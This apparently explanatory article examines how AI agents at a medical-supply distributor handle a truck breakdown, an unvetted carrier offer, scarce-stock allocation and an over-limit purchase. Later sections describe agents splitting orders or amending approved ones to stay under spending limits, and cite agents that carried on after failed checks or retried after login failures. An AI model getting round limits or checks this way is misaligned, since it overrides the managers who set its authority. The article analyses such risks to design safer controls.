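Mercury, a medical shipping company, made its chatbot safer to rely on by rebuilding it to read only verified, current documents. Its chief executive told TechTarget that he made his AI tools more reliable by narrowing what they are allowed to do. Someone has already decided which documents the company can rely on, so the chatbot doesn't have to judge which of two contradictory files to believe.

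This is a good solution for questions whose answers change slowly, such as which forms a shipment of blood samples needs. The evidence for it is one executive's account of his own product, with no error rates from before and after, but the reasoning is sound. Somebody has to keep the documents current, or the old problem will come back.

However, an agent confined to approved sources couldn't find the truck once those sources stopped updating, because a document verified last week doesn't contain Monday's position. For live events, the distributor would do better to let its agent read fairly widely but restrict what it may treat as established. The agent could report that a road is closed and that an outside site predicts a 7 a.m. arrival, while leaving the official arrival time marked "unknown" until the dispatch desk answers. Warehouse staff would find that less convenient than a time,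 but they could plan around it.

### An unlisted carrier for $4,200

The dispatch desk replies on Tuesday morning that the truck has broken down, the pumps are undamaged, and the carrier can't send another truck before Thursday. The agent offers the load to every carrier in the routing guide, but none is available before Thursday either, a day after both orders should ship. Then a carrier that isn't in the guide offers to collect the pumps from the roadside and deliver them early on Wednesday for $4,200, which is within the agent's $5,000 limit.

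Normally, the routing guide determines which carrier hauls a load. The transportation management system offers the load to the first carrier on the list at the agreed rate, and if that carrier declines, the system tries the next. FreightWaves' *Trucking market holds up in January* (2026) reported that US carriers rejected 9.97% of truckloads, either because they had no truck or because they could earn more on the spot market, where prices are set load by load. If carriers declined independently at that rate, three in a row would decline about once in a thousand loads. Such runs are likely to be more common than that, because a shortage affects all carriers at once and few keep a truck idle for a job with a day's notice.

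Trucks have been scarce in 2026. Land Line's *Spot rates up, trucking jobs flat* (2026) reports that in early November carriers were advertising 24% to 34% fewer trucks than a year earlier on DAT One, a load board (an online marketplace for freight), while load listings were up 22% to 47%. That works out to 1.6 to 2.2 times as many loads per truck. Spot rates, before fuel, were up to 35% higher. A distributor whose instructions cover only the routing guide will probably run out of listed carriers from time to time.

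### What vetting looks for

Before a shipper adds a carrier to its guide, it should check whether the carrier is safe, insured and experienced. Much of the information is public. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) rates carriers and scores them in areas such as unsafe driving, drivers' hours and vehicle maintenance. The Ritz Herald's *Freight Broker Liability After Montgomery*, an article that promotes a law firm, lists other warning signs: a very short operating history, repeated orders taking trucks or drivers out of service, and reopening under a new number to escape a bad record. According to the article, interstate carriers of general freight must have $750,000 of liability cover. That pays for harm to other people and their property, so the distributor would have to ask separately about insurance for the pumps.

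A recent court case shows what such checks can find. The broker C.H. Robinson hired a carrier called Caribe Transport II, and one of its trucks hit Shawn Montgomery's tractor-trailer, which had stopped at the roadside in Illinois. Montgomery lost a leg. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Supreme Court Ruling Puts Freight Broker Vetting Practices in Spotlight* reports his argument that the broker should not have hired Caribe, which had only a "conditional" safety rating and a history of problems with maintenance and drivers' hours. Caribe ran nine trucks and had three reported crashes in roughly the three months before the accident, according to Courthouse News' *Trucker gets Supreme Court support for injury suit against freight broker*.

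In May 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that federal trucking law does not block such a claim. SCOTUSblog's *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* words the holding broadly enough to cover any company that negligently hires another to move goods. That might include a shipper like the distributor, although the defendant, C.H. Robinson, was a broker. The court did not decide whether C.H. Robinson had been careless. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that brokers who act reasonably and use reputable carriers should be able to defend themselves. An agent that hires on price and availability alone would leave its company with a detailed record showing that nobody vetted the carrier.

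### Freight fraud

Even if a carrier has a good safety record, the person offering its services may not work for it. *Grand Theft Cargo* (Lacey, 2026) describes thieves who book loads using a real carrier's registration number and load board login. Often the broker has already vetted that carrier and used it without trouble. The thieves then send a driver, who may know nothing about the scheme, to collect the goods and take them somewhere else.

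Looking up the carrier may not expose a thief. The FBI reports that thieves change a carrier's contact details with the FMCSA and update its insurance information so that it can take loads it previously didn't accept. An agent that finds the carrier in the federal records and calls the number listed there could therefore reach the thief. Truck News' *CargoNet observes thefts declining in Q1, but it's not the full story* (2026) reports that other criminals buy a legitimate carrier outright and acquire its history along with its name.

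The FBI puts losses from cargo theft in the United States and Canada at nearly $725 million in 2025, 60% more than in 2024. Verisk, which owns CargoNet, had published the same figures three months earlier in *Cargo theft losses surge to estimated $725 million in 2025* (2026), so the FBI's figures don't independently confirm the industry's estimate. For 2026, FleetOwner's *Verisk CargoNet reports higher cargo theft losses despite fewer incidents* (2026) gives $718.9 million through September, up 39% on the same months of 2025. These totals cover every kind of cargo theft, including the simple theft of unattended trailers.

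A fictitious pickup, in which a thief poses as the carrier that is supposed to collect the load, is closer to the distributor's risk. These made up 25% of the incidents CargoNet recorded in the third quarter of 2026, up from 18% a year earlier. Their share rose because other crimes fell faster. Total incidents fell by a third to 547, while fictitious pickups fell from roughly 147 to 137.

That is a small number compared with all the loads trucks haul in a quarter, so an ordinary booking is quite safe. Pumps may not attract thieves either. Land Line's *Don't be a turkey* (2026) lists food and drink, household goods and electronics as the most common targets in Thanksgiving week. But the $4,200 offer is unusual because the carrier is new to the distributor, the job is urgent and the pumps have to change trucks along the way. Thieves also transfer loads between trucks to get them to an accomplice,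 so the driver who hands over the pumps could have trouble telling an honest recovery from a theft.

It also matters how the carrier heard about the job. An offer is expected if the agent advertised the load, but suspicious if the carrier made contact first and already knew the shipment number. The outside tracking site from Monday is one place the number might have leaked.

The FBI advises companies to confirm pickups through a second channel before they release a load. The distributor can call a listed carrier at a number it has used for years, but it has no such number for an unlisted carrier. If an agent calls a number that the new carrier gave it, the call does not independently verify the carrier.

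### What the spending limit leaves open

One can fairly argue that the agent is allowed to accept the offer. The distributor gave it $5,000 per load to get goods delivered, and people in freight know that routing guides sometimes fail. No instruction prohibits unlisted carriers, and a manager who wanted to prohibit them could have said so.

The weakness in this argument is that the $5,000 limit applies only to the freight bill, while the hire also entrusts 300 pumps to an unfamiliar carrier. The average theft CargoNet documented in 2026 was $448,456, about 90 times the limit. The pumps may be worth far less than that, but the limit doesn't depend on their value.

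A price limit is also a poor way to screen out fraud, because a thief who never intends to deliver can quote any price. When trucks are scarce, the limit could lead the agent to reject an honest carrier that wants $5,500 and accept a dishonest one that asks for $4,200. Whoever set the limit probably assumed that the agent would choose from the routing guide, where somebody had already decided which carriers to trust. Nobody has made that decision for carriers outside the guide, and the agent can't infer from a price limit which of them to trust.

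Depending on the contract, the original carrier may have to arrange or pay for the recovery. The agent should ask about that before it considers any offer, because otherwise the distributor could pay for something it was already owed.

Changing a route raises the same problem even when the carrier is approved. In another hypothetical, from Foley & Lardner, an agent reroutes a temperature-sensitive shipment to avoid a forecast bottleneck. The new route passes through extreme temperatures that damage the goods, and the manufacturer may also face product liability claims. This could happen even with a reputable carrier and a cheap detour. The agent needed to know what temperatures the goods could withstand, and a spending limit doesn't contain that information.

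An afternoon of heat probably wouldn't damage the pumps, but they could still be lost if their destination were changed. Verisk (2026) later warned that a criminal who changes the delivery address or contact after pickup can get around controls that check only the choice of carrier. The distributor therefore has to decide separately whether its agent may choose a carrier, change a route and change a destination. Foley & Lardner similarly recommend setting thresholds for volumes and routing changes as well as for dollars, and having a person review anything beyond them.

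### The case for letting the agent book

Waiting is risky too. Brad Forester, who runs the supply chain consultancy JBF Consulting, told TechTarget that companies can face penalties when they miss shipment agreements. The distributor is 130 pumps short for Wednesday, so the recovery would cost about $32 for each pump it needs on time. That could be cheap compared with a penalty, if the hospital group's contract has a penalty clause. The offer may be gone in an hour, and the load could be stolen where it is, since some thieves specialize in unattended trailers.

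Dispatchers deal with situations like this every day. An experienced dispatcher might make two phone calls, decide the unlisted carrier sounds all right, and have the pumps moving before lunch. If the distributor has always been happy with that, it seems odd to hold an agent to a stricter standard.

Elenjickal makes a related argument for speed, reporting that a FourKites agent cut the time Coca-Cola took to answer "where's my truck" queries from 90 minutes to seconds. The figure comes from the company selling the agent, but it's plausible. It supports giving agents more freedom to look things up and ask questions, since those tasks took up the time, but it isn't evidence that agents should hire carriers.

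The comparison with dispatchers is harder to answer, and it's partly right. Dispatchers make mistakes, and some of what they do on a busy day would probably count as overstepping on close review. But a dispatcher has learned over the years what her boss will accept, and she may know somebody who has used the carrier, while the agent has only what was written down. A thief who finds an approach that works on one company's agent can also try it on every other load that agent handles, and on other companies that use the same product.

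The agent would be most useful at night and on holidays, when no dispatchers are working, but fraud is also more likely to succeed then. Land Line reports that CargoNet attributes much of the rise in theft around Thanksgiving to short staffing. Keith Lewis, CargoNet's vice president of operations, says the groups behind these schemes plan around the calendar.

Whether the gamble is worth taking depends on numbers the agent doesn't have. Suppose the load is worth 20 times what the distributor would save by getting it on Wednesday instead of Thursday. A 5% chance of losing the load would then cancel out the savings. The risk of a real carrier being dishonest is far lower than 5%, so the distributor should probably take the offer if it is confident the carrier is real. It could gain that confidence by vetting the carrier and calling it through a second channel.

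Much of this work doesn't require authority to hire anyone. The agent can ask the original carrier who is responsible for the recovery, look up the new carrier's safety record, request its insurance certificate and find out how long the offer stands. It can then give this information to the transport manager, who would have one decision to make instead of an hour of phone calls. Until she decides, the agent shouldn't tell the new carrier exactly where the broken-down truck is.

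## A warehouse agent with two orders for the same stock

While the transport manager considers the $4,200 truck, the warehouse agent has to prepare Wednesday's shipments. It has 320 pumps for orders that total 450. Its login lets it change either customer's reservation, but nobody has told it which customer should go short.

### From promise to truck

Confirming an order promises the customer a quantity and a date, and an order system can do this before the goods are in the building. The distributor's system confirmed both orders because it counted the 300 pumps on the truck.

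SAP's *Acquiring a Basic Understanding of Backorder Processing (BOP)* explains that this kind of check works first come, first served. Each confirmed order leaves less available for later orders, even if a later one matters more. If an expected delivery then slips, the order keeps its old confirmation until somebody runs another process to revise it. So on Tuesday morning the distributor's screens still show two confirmed orders.

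Suppose the wholesaler ordered first, and the system has reserved 250 of the pumps on the shelf for it. The hospital group's reservation covers the other 70 and 130 of those on the truck. Some software lets a company reserve goods it has ordered but not received, as Microsoft's *Describe inventory reservations, picking and packing, replenishment, and shipments* notes.

Oracle's *Guidelines for Reserving Inventory* describes a reservation task that would handle these orders differently. It uses only stock in the warehouse, and it reserves either the whole quantity on an order line or nothing. It would reserve 250 pumps for the wholesaler and none for the hospital group, leaving 70 that any later order could claim.

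Software vendors often call changeable reservations "soft" and firm ones "hard", but they define the terms differently. In Microsoft's *Inventory Visibility reservations*, a soft reservation is an early claim that keeps two sales channels from selling the same item, and a hard one replaces it as the order moves towards the warehouse. In Oracle's *Soft-Reserved Items*, a soft reservation already keeps other orders from taking the stock at the fulfilment stage. IBM's *Inventory item reservations* distinguishes the two partly by timing. A hard reservation is for a need within a set period, and other requests can't supersede it. If a company tells its agent that it may move soft reservations but not hard ones, switching software could change the agent's authority even if the instruction stays the same.

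After the reservation, the distributor releases the order, which tells warehouse staff to pick it. Each step makes a change of mind more expensive.

| Step | What the distributor has done | What a change requires |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Confirmed a quantity and date | Revising the order and telling the customer |
| Reservation | Assigned pumps to the order | Cancelling some or all of the reservation |
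| Release | Told staff to pick the pumps | Cancelling the picking work first |
| Picking | Moved the pumps to the dock | Cancelling the work and putting the pumps back |
| Shipping | Sent the pumps | Asking the customer to return them |

Reservations are harder to change once an order has been released to the warehouse. Oracle's *Reserve Unreleased Orders* describes how users can edit or delete them by hand before release. In Microsoft's software, a user who tries to cancel a released order may get an error message because warehouse work depends on the reservation. Microsoft advises cancelling the work and returning the stock to its place before trying again. The distributor releases Wednesday's orders at 2 p.m. on Tuesday, so until then it can change the reservations without having to undo warehouse work.

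### What each plan costs

Under the wholesaler's contract, the distributor owes $40 for each late pump. The hospital group's contract has no penalty.

| Plan | Hospital group gets | Wholesaler gets | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group first | 200 | 120 | $5,200 |
| Wholesaler first | 70 | 250 | $0 |
| Proportional split | 142 | 178 | $2,880 |

The proportional split gives each customer about 71% of its order, because 320 is 71% of 450.

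An agent with instructions to minimize cost will serve the wholesaler first. It has no reason to choose the split, and a little algebra shows why. Let *x* be the number of late hospital pumps and *h* the cost that the distributor puts on each one. The wholesaler is then short by 130 − *x*, so the total cost is

40(130 − *x*) + *hx* = 5,200 + (*h* − 40)*x*.

If *h* is below $40, every pump moved from the hospital group to the wholesaler saves money, so the agent moves as many as it can, but if *h* is above $40, it moves none. Nobody has given the agent a value for *h*, so in effect it uses zero. A manager might still prefer the split because it seems fair, or because 58 late pumps would be a nuisance to the hospitals and 130 would be a crisis, but the agent's cost formula includes neither reason.

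Because the wholesaler ordered first, the cheapest plan requires no changes. The agent would leave the reservations alone and release the orders at 2 p.m., and its log would show nothing unusual. If the hospital group had ordered first, the same instruction would have led the agent to take 130 pumps out of the hospitals' reservation, and somebody might have noticed the change.

The plan also determines whether the truck is worth paying for. If the distributor serves the hospital group first, paying $4,200 to get the pumps on time avoids a $5,200 penalty and saves $1,000. If it serves the wholesaler first, the truck avoids no penalty and looks like a waste of money. Two agents that each minimized cost could leave the hospitals short and then turn down the truck that would have supplied them.

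### A priority that exists only in people's heads

The distributor's rule that hospitals come first is a habit. When pumps ran short in the past, the warehouse supervisor moved the reservations by hand, and somebody in sales apologized to the other customer. The supervisor had good reason to do this, since a hospital may need its pumps to treat patients or keep a building running, while the wholesaler will probably put most of its pumps on a shelf. But nobody entered the rule in any system, and the supervisor is on holiday this week.

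Cesar Oliveira, chief operating officer of the software company A2go.ai, argues in SupplyChainBrain's *Why AI Agents Fail to Deliver Supply Chain Results* that companies rarely put such knowledge in a form an agent can use. His examples include service rules for particular customers and informal ways of escalating a problem. Oliveira has a commercial interest in this problem, but academic researchers describe it too. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) notes that much of the information an inventory model needs "lives in human memory and informal language".

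The agent could check old records to see what staff usually do. If it found that they had cancelled other customers' reservations five times to supply hospitals, it might conclude that hospitals always come first. But all five cases could have involved one hospital with a burst pipe. An agent that finds such a pattern should ask a manager whether a rule exists rather than infer one from the records.

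A late delivery can also cost the distributor money when the contract has no penalty. The hospital group may be able to claim its losses, and it can buy its next pumps elsewhere. If the distributor earns $60 on each pump, losing 87 future sales would cost it slightly more than the whole $5,200.

Agents seem bad at noticing this kind of delayed cost. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, had models do the buying for a simulated produce wholesaler for 90 days at a time. In 323 runs across nine models, restaurants and caterers that received short deliveries ordered less in the following weeks. In 69 of those runs, the model wrote that its own short deliveries had caused orders to fall, but in only 12 of the 69 did it also extend protection against further shortfalls to all six customers within three days. In one run,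 Claude Opus 5.5 attributed the falling orders to outside demand on day 33 and didn't turn on the protection until day 71.

The simulated customers were programmed to cut their orders, so the test can't show how a real hospital group would react. It also tested an agent's buying decisions rather than how it divides stock between customers. Still, it suggests that a company shouldn't count on an agent to work out the value of a customer's goodwill from sales records.

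### Whose decision it is

The sales department has a good claim to decide, because it made both promises and will have to explain the broken one. But the sales manager personally promised the wholesaler all 250 pumps, so he is hardly neutral. Operations knows what can ship on Wednesday and how a delay would affect Thursday's work, but it may know little about what either customer will do with the pumps.

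The contract doesn't settle which order to fill first. Its penalty clause sets only what the distributor owes the wholesaler for lateness, and the distributor could reasonably decide that supplying the hospitals is worth paying $5,200.

That leaves the warehouse, which acts last but is in the worst position to choose between customers. If a company lets its warehouse agent change reservations but doesn't say which order has priority, it unintentionally leaves the decision to the warehouse. A better choice is someone responsible for both customers, such as a general manager, with sales and operations supplying the facts.

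Software descriptions don't settle which order should get the stock either. Microsoft's *Sales order reservations* gives a large, urgent order from an important customer as a reason to cancel other reservations, but each company has to decide which customers are important. SAP's *Logistics Assistant* includes an agent that automatically resolves issues "to keep customer promises", which is little help when two promises conflict.

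### Recommending, holding and taking

The distributor can give its agent three separate permissions. The most limited is permission to recommend a plan, which requires only read access to the orders, contracts and stock records. But if the agent sends the general manager the table of penalties with the $0 row at the top, she may approve the plan without noticing that the table has no figure for the cost of delaying the hospitals' orders. The agent should tell her that the figure is missing.

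The second permission is to hold stock, which means keeping pumps from being released while somebody decides. If both customers accept part deliveries, the agent needs to hold only 130 of the 320 pumps. Each of the three plans gives the hospital group at least 70 and the wholesaler at least 120, so staff can start picking those 190 at once. By the time the manager considers the rest, they may know whether the truck is coming and may have nothing left to decide.

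A hold still keeps the pumps from a third customer who might need them, and if it lasts past the last picking shift, all 130 will be late. It should therefore end at a set time, and a named person should make the decision before then.

Taking stock from a confirmed order is much more serious, because the company has told that customer to expect the goods. It also takes two steps, releasing the stock and reserving it for the other order, which an agent could easily treat as one. Certinia's *Reverse Allocating a Sales Order Line Item* explains that reversing an allocation returns the stock to the general pool. If the agent releases 130 of the wholesaler's pumps and doesn't immediately reserve them for the hospital group, an automatic process could assign them to a third order, and both original customers would be worse off.

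A company can build some of these distinctions into its software. Oracle's *Soft-Reserved Items* describes a setting that makes users manage reservations for chosen items through a shortage screen. Microsoft's software can block an order line that has no soft reservation, show a warning, or ignore the problem. A warning suits a clerk who will stop and ask a colleague. Blocking is safer for agents, because an agent may read the warning and carry on, as some of the agents tested in *HANDBOOK.md* did after a check failed.

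### When the records are wrong

All of these plans depend on the warehouse having 320 pumps. Suppose a forklift damaged 15 of them last week and nobody updated the record. Under the proportional split, if staff pick the hospital group's 142 first, they will find only 163 for the wholesaler instead of 178, which adds $600 to the penalty. If they pick the wholesaler's pumps first, the hospitals get 127 instead of 142. Which customer staff pick for first may depend on which pallet is nearer the door.

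The agent can also underestimate the available stock. Oracle's *Reserve Unreleased Orders* warns that if a company cancels an order before release, a reservation made by hand stays in place until someone deletes it or runs a clean-up process. If the distributor had another 40 pumps still reserved for a cancelled order, its real shortage would be 90, and the agent would be allocating stock based on a shortage inflated by a clerical mistake.

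Records can also disagree. In an example from Microsoft's *Inventory Visibility reservations*, one system shows 100 pieces available while another has already set ten aside for an online order. An agent that reads only the first system could promise those ten pieces to another customer.

TechRadar's *AI agents shouldn’t run your supply chain*, written by a director at the sensor company Wiliot, argues that agents need to know the real condition of goods and not just what somebody last recorded. The article is right about the risk, but it gives no figures for how often records are wrong, and Wiliot sells a remedy. When the stock is 320 pumps in one building, a person can count them by hand. The agent can ask for a count on Tuesday morning without changing either reservation, and it should do so before anyone argues over the last 15 pumps.

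### Fixed rules and judgement

SAP's software can divide scarce stock by fixed rules. A company sorts its orders into groups and gives each group a strategy. Orders under "Win" get their full quantity on the requested date, those under "Lose" have their confirmation cancelled, and those under "Redistribute" may end up better or worse off. If the distributor put hospitals under "Win" and wholesalers under "Redistribute", the hospital group would get 200 pumps and the wholesaler 120. If wholesalers were under "Lose" instead, the wholesaler would get none, even with 120 pumps left on the shelf. Because the result is predictable, people can object to it before there is a shortage.

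Choosing the rule is harder than applying it. *Simultaneous supply and demand constraints in input-output networks* (2021), a study of the economic effects of Covid-19, compares proportional rationing with serving the largest customers first, serving customers in random order, and a mixed rule that favours businesses over final consumers. Serving the largest first would favour the wholesaler, whose order is bigger by 50 pumps. None of the four rules depends on how badly a customer needs the goods.

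*Fair Dynamic Rationing* (2021) makes a mathematical case for the proportional rule. It proves that when people with different needs arrive one after another, a simple and transparent version of proportional allocation divides a limited supply with the best possible guarantees on two measures of fairness. This result would be useful if more orders arrived on Tuesday afternoon. But giving everyone a similar share of what they asked for is only one idea of fairness, and the warehouse supervisor evidently has a different one.

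The research so far gives little reason to rely on an agent's own sense of fairness. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 models distribute tasks among 12 recipients, which were smaller language models of varying ability. Most of the 20 favoured efficiency at the expense of equality, and all of them spread the tasks less evenly than a random draw did. Threats and temptations in the instructions changed their allocations. Developers have since replaced many of these models, and giving more work to recipients who do it well isn't obviously unfair. Still, if pressure can change an allocation, an agent that reads the company's email may favour whichever customer complains more forcefully.

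Newer models also differ from people in what they call fair. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave models questions that 150 people had already answered about whether their share of some treasure was acceptable or they would rather swap. The seven models in the main comparison matched individual human answers only 55% to 67% of the time, and more advanced reasoning didn't reliably improve the match. The models' reasons depended more on how the researchers asked the question than on how the treasure was divided. The study left out fairness based on need, so its results don't show whether a model would put hospitals first.

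Fixed rules did fairly well in the wholesale simulation. Only three of the 16 models that Bansal and colleagues tested earned more on average than a simple, fixed buying rule. The best, GPT-6 Astra, made $7,749 per 90 days, compared with $6,412 for the rule. A program that followed the written-out practices of experienced wholesalers made $10,795, more than any model. That result supports writing the supervisor's knowledge into the instructions.

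Amazon has combined the two approaches in its warehouses. *Eluna* (Liu, Sreekar et al., 2026) describes an agent that follows procedures written as branching charts. It sees an outline of the relevant part of the chart and gets the full instructions for a step only when it reaches that step, because models made more mistakes when shown the whole procedure. One version reads requests about damaged, expired or recalled stock, checks which items qualify and sends staff to pick them. Experts who reviewed a sample of its work estimated that it was correct 94.4% of the time. It passed 2.2% of requests to people because the procedure didn't cover them.

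These are Amazon's own figures, and deciding which damaged stock to pull is easier than deciding which customer to disappoint. The distributor can learn more from a second version, which diagnoses conveyor faults. Liu and colleagues traced its remaining errors to gaps in the procedures and poor data rather than to the agent's reasoning. The distributor's procedures have the same kind of gap, which a better model wouldn't fill.

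Another approach is to have a language model turn written allocation rules into a mathematical problem, which conventional software then solves. *Solver-Verified Formulation Generation and Selection for Multi-Warehouse Inventory Allocation* (2026) describes this method and tests it on data from the Chinese retailer JD.com. The software does the calculations instead of the model, which would matter more with 200 competing orders than with two. But somebody still has to supply the rules, including how much a late hospital pump matters.

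Rules can miss exceptions. Suppose the hospital group's pumps are for a new wing that won't open until March, while 60 of the wholesaler's are going straight to a clinic whose own pumps have failed. A rule that puts hospitals first would send the pumps to a storeroom while the clinic waited. An agent that reads the order notes and emails might notice this, which is an advantage over the older software. However, the wholesaler's buyer has a reason to lie about the clinic, and the agent can't easily tell whether he is lying. It should hold the contested pumps and show his email to the general manager, who can phone the clinic before 2 p.m.

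## A procurement agent that could place an order itself

While the general manager works out who should get the pumps in the warehouse, the procurement agent finds more. On Tuesday morning, a supplier that normally sells valves to the distributor offers 130 pumps of the right model at $180 each, for delivery early on Wednesday. That would be enough to fill both customers' orders. The pumps would cost $23,400, which is under the agent's limit of $25,000 per purchase order, but urgent freight would add $3,900 and bring the total to $27,300, which is over the limit.

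The agent has a standing instruction to keep pumps in stock, and its login lets it create a purchase order and send it to a supplier. The distributor has approved this supplier for valves but has never considered it for pumps.

### From stock alert to payment

A purchase usually starts when stock falls below a set level and the system raises an alert. *Flowr* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes how procurement staff at large supermarkets then handle the order by hand. To work out how much to buy, they compare the stock with the sales forecast, the supplier's delivery time and its minimum order. They write a purchase order, and a category manager approves it before it goes to the supplier. The supplier may confirm all or part of it, and some suppliers don't answer until somebody chases them.

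| Step | What happens | How far the buyer is committed |
|---|---|---|
| Stock alert | The system reports low stock | Not at all |
| Requisition | An employee or agent asks to buy | Not at all outside the company |
| Purchase order | The buyer sends the supplier a quantity, price and date | The supplier can now accept |
| Acceptance | The supplier confirms the order or ships the goods | Usually committed |
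| Receipt | The warehouse counts and inspects the goods | Owes payment for what it keeps |
| Payment | Accounts staff check the invoice and pay it | The money has gone |

The company is usually committed once the supplier accepts the order, although an existing contract between them may make the purchase order binding on its own. Whether an agent's unauthorized order binds the company is a separate legal question. On an ordinary order, a buyer who notices a mistake may have a day or two to withdraw the order. The valve supplier has to load the pumps on Tuesday afternoon, so it will probably accept within minutes. A manager who reviews the agent's orders at the end of the day would see this one after the distributor had already committed to it.

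The timing of human approval is easy to get wrong, even in a system designed around it. Bandara and colleagues built a set of agents for a supermarket chain and write that a person approves every important step, including supplier orders. But in their description, the procurement agent simultaneously sends its draft order to a manager and to a second agent that deals with suppliers. This is safe only if the second agent waits for the manager's answer.

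### Separate duties and matching documents

Companies usually divide the steps of a purchase among several people, which is called separation of duties. One employee requests the goods, another approves the request, the warehouse confirms that they arrived, and accounts staff pay. A clerk who controlled all four steps could order from his brother's company, confirm a delivery that never came and pay the bill. The division also catches honest mistakes, because the person who approves the order hasn't already decided that it's necessary.

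An agent can undo this arrangement without anyone intending it. If the distributor gives its procurement agent a login that lets it raise requisitions, approve those under $25,000 and send the orders, the agent does the work of three people and can approve its own requests below that limit.

Before paying an invoice, accounts staff normally compare it with the purchase order and the warehouse's receipt, a check known as three-way matching. If the distributor ordered 130 pumps, received 125 and was billed for 130, the invoice would be $900 too high and the staff would hold the payment.

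Matching protects a company from paying for goods it didn't order or didn't get, but it doesn't check whether the order was legitimate. If the agent orders 130 pumps without authority, and 130 pumps arrive with a correct invoice, everything matches. The check might catch the freight in this case. If the order shows $23,400 and the invoice is for $27,300, accounts will ask about the other $3,900, but the pumps will already be in a hospital by then.

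### Does "keep pumps in stock" permit an order?

The agent has some reason to think it is allowed to place orders, since a company would have no reason to set a limit per purchase order for an agent that could never place one. But the manager who set the limit may have been thinking only of routine restocking, or also of emergencies like this one, and the agent can't tell which.

Inventory planners use a figure called the inventory position, which is the stock on hand, plus goods ordered but not yet received, minus goods owed to customers. For the pumps, that is

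320 + 300 − 450 = 170.

By this measure, the distributor already has enough pumps, so an ordinary restocking rule would not trigger an order. The problem is timing, because 300 of the pumps are on a broken-down truck until Thursday. An agent told to "keep pumps in stock" could use either calculation, and if it counts only the pumps on the shelf, it will find a shortage of 130 and buy that many.

The purchase may well be a good idea. Once the truck's load arrived, the distributor would have 300 pumps left over instead of 170, but it would probably sell the extra ones eventually. If storing and financing them costs 2% of their price a month, that comes to $468 a month at first. The main extra cost is the urgent freight, and $3,900 is less than the $4,200 for a recovery truck or the $5,200 penalty for supplying the hospitals first. A manager could reasonably say yes based on those figures, but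 the agent can't tell from them whether it may decide for her. If the transportation agent also hires the truck, the distributor will pay $8,100 to avoid a $5,200 penalty. Both agents would still be within their own limits if freight doesn't count towards the procurement agent's.

### Does the limit include freight?

If freight doesn't count toward the limit, the agent's authority depends on how the supplier lays out its prices. The supplier quoted $180 per pump plus $30 of freight for each. If it had quoted $210 per pump with free delivery, the total would be the same $27,300, but the order would be over the limit whether or not freight counts.

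Leaving freight out can make sense when a company pays for transport from a different budget, or when a buyer's limit exists mainly to control the prices she agrees with suppliers. But if the distributor set the limit to control how much it could lose on one bad decision, the limit should apply to the order's full cost, including freight. Otherwise, an agent could spend $24,000 on goods and $10,000 on flying them in, and still be within its limit. Taxes and import duties raise the same problem.

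The agent can't tell from the instruction which purpose the distributor had in mind. Until someone clarifies this, the agent should use the total of $27,300 and treat the order as one it can't approve.

### May the agent split the order?

The agent could split the purchase into two orders of 65 pumps, one for $11,700 and the other for $15,600 including freight. Each order would be under the limit, though together they come to $27,300. The wording "$25,000 per purchase order" allows this, but it makes the limit meaningless, because a buyer could get any purchase under the limit by dividing it into enough orders.

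Buyers sometimes have honest reasons for placing several orders. Two depots may need separate deliveries, or no single supplier may have enough stock. A useful test is whether the buyer would have placed separate orders if there had been no limit. Here the pumps come from one supplier, on one truck, to cover one shortage, so without the limit there would clearly have been a single order.

An agent might split an order without meaning to evade a rule. If the software rejects an order for $27,300, the agent may treat the rejection as an obstacle to its task, as the agent at PocketOS did when its login failed, and try again with a smaller quantity. The log would show a rejected order followed by two successful ones a few seconds later. That pattern is easy to search for, but only if the software also records rejected orders.

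Limits also catch mistakes, and splitting orders removes this protection. Foley & Lardner describe an agent that misreads duplicated demand data and buys too much, which leaves its company with storage costs, write-downs and arguments over cancelled orders. If the hospital group's order appeared twice in the distributor's records, the agent would calculate a shortage of 330 pumps and try to spend $59,400. The limit would stop that order, and somebody would probably find the duplicate. If the agent split the purchase into three orders of 110 pumps, each would cost $19,800 and pass.

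The agent could also buy fewer pumps. With the full freight charge included, 117 pumps cost $24,960. That would leave the distributor 13 short, at a cost of at most $520 in penalties, and the agent could report the shortfall to a manager. The smaller order respects the limit if the agent is allowed to make this kind of purchase, but ordering the other 13 pumps the next morning would amount to splitting the order.

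### Does approval for valves cover pumps?

Part of the valve supplier's approval still applies when it sells pumps, because the distributor presumably confirmed that the company exists, that its bank details are right and that it delivers what it promises. This puts the procurement agent in a better position than the transportation agent with its unlisted carrier, since nobody has to question whether the supplier is legitimate.

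Other checks depend on the product. The distributor doesn't know whether the manufacturer has authorized this supplier to sell its pumps, and without that authorization the manufacturer may not honor the warranty. The hospitals may require a certificate that the supplier has never had to produce for valves. The prices and return terms in the existing contract may apply only to valves, in which case the distributor would be buying 130 pumps on whatever terms the supplier prints on its invoice.

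Software may record all this as a single word, "approved", next to the supplier's name. An agent that reads the field can't tell that whoever approved the supplier was deciding a different question. The distributor could record approval by supplier and product category, but that takes more upkeep, and buyers would complain whenever a supplier added something to its catalogue.

### Is a changed order a new purchase?

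Suppose a manager approved an $8,000 order for valves from the same supplier last week, and the order is still open. The agent could add the pumps and the freight to that order. The order would total $35,300, but the change would go through if the software checks the limit only when somebody creates an order. The log would show an amendment to an approved order.

The manager approved $8,000 of valves, so $27,300 of pumps is a new purchase, even under the same reference number. The same reasoning applies to a change in quantity, such as from ten valves to a thousand. But it would be silly to apply it to every correction, because most managers would rather not approve an order again when the supplier raises its price by 50 cents or moves a delivery by a day.

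A workable rule might be for the agent to compare the changed order with the last version somebody approved. It would need approval for a new product, a new delivery address or a cost increase above some small amount, but not for other changes. If the agent compared each version only with the previous one, it could keep adding $500 at a time indefinitely without needing approval.

### Employees who buy outside the agreed contracts

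Employees have been buying outside their company's negotiated contracts for much longer than AI agents have. Purchasing managers call this maverick buying. Some employees don't know that a contract exists. Others know, but the contracted supplier is out of stock, or the official process takes a week when a nearby shop could supply the item in ten minutes. Many believe they have found a better price, and a few benefit personally.

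The employee who finds a better price can still cost the company money. Suppose the distributor's regular pump manufacturer pays a 2% rebate in any year when the distributor buys at least 2,000 pumps. At $180 each, the rebate is worth at least $7,200. Buying 130 pumps from the valve supplier instead might leave the distributor just short of 2,000, and the lost rebate would be more than it spent on urgent freight. The valve supplier's quote would not show this loss to the employee or the agent.

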